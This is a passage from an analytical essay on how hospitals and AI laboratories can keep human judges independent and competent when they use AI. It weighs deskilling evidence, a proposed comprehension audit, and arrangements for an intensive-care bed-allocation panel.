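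The colonoscopy studies give the best clues. After the AI tool arrived, the Polish doctors in effect alternated between working with and without it. Each did an average of 34 unaided procedures in three months, and their detection rate still fell. If the tool caused the fall, about 11 unaided procedures a month were not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian doctors, whose unaided rate showed no significant decline, were working after the tool was no longer in use. Separate blocks of time without AI may therefore preserve skill better than a few unaided cases each week. That is a guess from two studies that differed in many other ways, but a hospital could test it by assigning doctors to one schedule or the other.

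Practice can build skill. Raters' unaided scores in the DeepMind study rose from 75.1% to 82.7% over several rounds, although some raters had used AI help in between. Part of that gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

Lin and colleagues argue that periodic manual work is an incomplete remedy, because doing a task by hand is a different skill from noticing that a system has done it wrong. A doctor who writes her own treatment plans every Friday practises medicine, but she doesn't practise finding the one bad plan among forty that an AI wrote. To practise that, she would have to read AI output during her AI-free time, so that time would no longer be free of exposure.

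Alternating periods with and without AI does less for a judge's independence. Suppose a judge would give up order of arrival only for a rule that saved at least 20 extra lives each winter, but after three months with an assistant, she would do it for 15. If she returns to 20 after three months without it, the hospital will see her answers change with her use of AI and can investigate. If the change is permanent, she will answer 15 in every later period, and comparing her months with and without AI will show no difference. Only a record of her answers from before she first used AI would reveal the shift, so alternation is worst at detecting permanent changes, which matter most.

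The length of the break matters too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same scans twice, with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. A break like that helps readers forget the images, but it may be much too short to undo a habitual way of thinking about patients.

### Working with AI and answering without it

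The last arrangement does not limit daily use but checks what people can do without help. Its theoretical basis is the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which Lin and colleagues divide into three abilities. Verification means proving an output wrong by finding a contradiction or an unsupported step. Reconstruction means rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure when the system fails. Boundary awareness means recognising that evidence is missing and that somebody should stop or ask for help. Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. An intensive-care doctor who can always explain a model's reasoning but never notices when a patient is unlike anyone in the model's records falls below the threshold.

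They distinguish this from automation bias, which concerns how someone behaves at the moment of decision. A careful user who seldom defers to AI can still fall below the threshold over the years because she no longer rebuilds arguments for herself. More accurate AI would make this decline harder to notice because fewer failures would reveal it.

To apply the threshold in a field, an institution would specify what a person must understand, how to test it without AI, and what counts as failure. For health care, Lin and colleagues suggest, among other tests, asking doctors to review charts with planted errors. If people fall short, the institution should redesign how they use AI, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone else.

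The paper argues that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, but it gives no data to support this. Understanding might decline gradually, and then any pass mark would be set by convention. The planted-error tests would be useful either way, since they show how many faults a person finds.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield turn the threshold into a procedure for AI laboratories. Auditors examine individual contributions, such as a new training method or the conclusions of an experiment. Whoever directed the work is accountable for all of it, however much AI did. Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs. They then call a meeting at short notice so that people can't learn the material in the meantime, because the audit is meant to assess what the team understood when it approved the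 work.

The table sets out their three depths of understanding and adapts them to the hospitals' bed rule.

| Required depth | In AI research | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the process that produced it | How the rule ranks patients, whose records the model uses, and what counts as survival |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results | How often the predictions are right, and for which patients they are worst |
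| Limited | Inner workings of the model and root causes of its behaviour | Why the model gives one patient a 62% chance and a similar one 58% |

A team passes, passes on condition that it fills a gap, or fails. After a failure, the laboratory may not release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until auditors have verified that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. Restrictions stay in place during an appeal. Individuals face no punishment, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

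Random sampling keeps the number of audits manageable. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only a tenth would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully when they might be audited. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

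Their case that laboratories need such audits is based partly on data from public code. In a sample of open-source AI projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by mid-2026 to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for changes without such signs. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though comments are an imperfect measure of attention, and the data don't show whether audits would help.

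No laboratory has yet tried such an audit, and the proposal describes its own grading rules as immature. It recommends a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, which would take two auditors about 1,000 hours and the laboratory's staff about 150 hours. The pilot would test whether auditors agree with each other at least 90% of the time. If it found few gaps in understanding, though, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were poor at detecting gaps.

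Audits also test understanding rather than values, so a judge whose priorities had shifted over two years of using an assistant could still pass by explaining every detail of the survival model.

### Two arrangements for the intensive-care panel

Deciding first and answering without AI are the best pair for the hospitals, because each covers a weakness in the other. Deciding first leaves a record of what judges thought before this AI could influence them, but does not test whether they could find a fault. Audits in which judges answer without AI test that, but not their values. The other arrangements fit this case less well, because evidence without verdicts stopped helping practised raters, a briefed panel depends on its briefers for competence, and alternation can miss a lasting change in values.

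Before anyone opened the AI's report, each of twelve judges would choose between patients described in pairs and state how many extra lives would justify giving up first come, first served. The judges would then study tables of admissions, refusals, transfers and deaths, and list what a sound survival model would have to account for. Finally, they would read the report, leaving its recommendation until last, and answer the same questions again.

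Suppose that nine of the twelve judges said at the start that age should never count, and five say so afterwards. Two of the four who changed their minds cite a passage about how rarely patients over 85 recover from a particular treatment, a claim another doctor can check. The other two say only that the report was convincing. The hospitals can treat those two judges' answers with caution and ask them again in a few months, though they have no proof of value drift.

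Next, independent examiners would question the panel with AI switched off. They might ask how the model counts a patient who moves to a larger hospital. If nobody on the panel knew that the model counts her as having left the hospital alive, the panel would fail on a point that requires deep understanding. The examiners could also plant an error in a copy of the report, such as a survival rate that contradicts the tables, and see whether anyone found it.

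If the panel failed, the hospitals would have to delay the rule, and delay may do more harm in a hospital than in a laboratory. If the rule would save 35 lives over a three-month winter, each month of delay would mean about 12 more deaths. If the model were wrong, waiting might save lives. The hospitals would therefore need to hold the examination in the autumn and agree in advance to keep using order of arrival if the panel failed.

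AI would still influence the first answers of judges who use it every day. The hospitals could compare those answers with an unexposed panel's.

| Arrangement | Does the judge stay independent? | Does the judge stay competent? | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first, then see the AI's view | Yes for the case at hand, but not from earlier exposure | Yes, if she can form a first view alone | Studies of medical readers, who still gave up some correct answers when the AI was wrong |
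| AI explains or finds evidence but gives no verdict | Partly, because explanations and choices of evidence can carry a slant | Yes, with most benefit for beginners | One large experiment on fact-checking; no comparison of review quality from ICML |
| Experts who use AI brief an unexposed panel | From the tools, but not from the briefers | Only through the briefers | Indirect |
| Alternate periods with and without AI | Weakly, since a lasting change in values would not show | Probably, but nobody knows how much practice is enough | Two colonoscopy studies that point in different directions |
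| Work with AI, answer questions without it | Not tested by the audit | Tested directly | A proposal with no trial |
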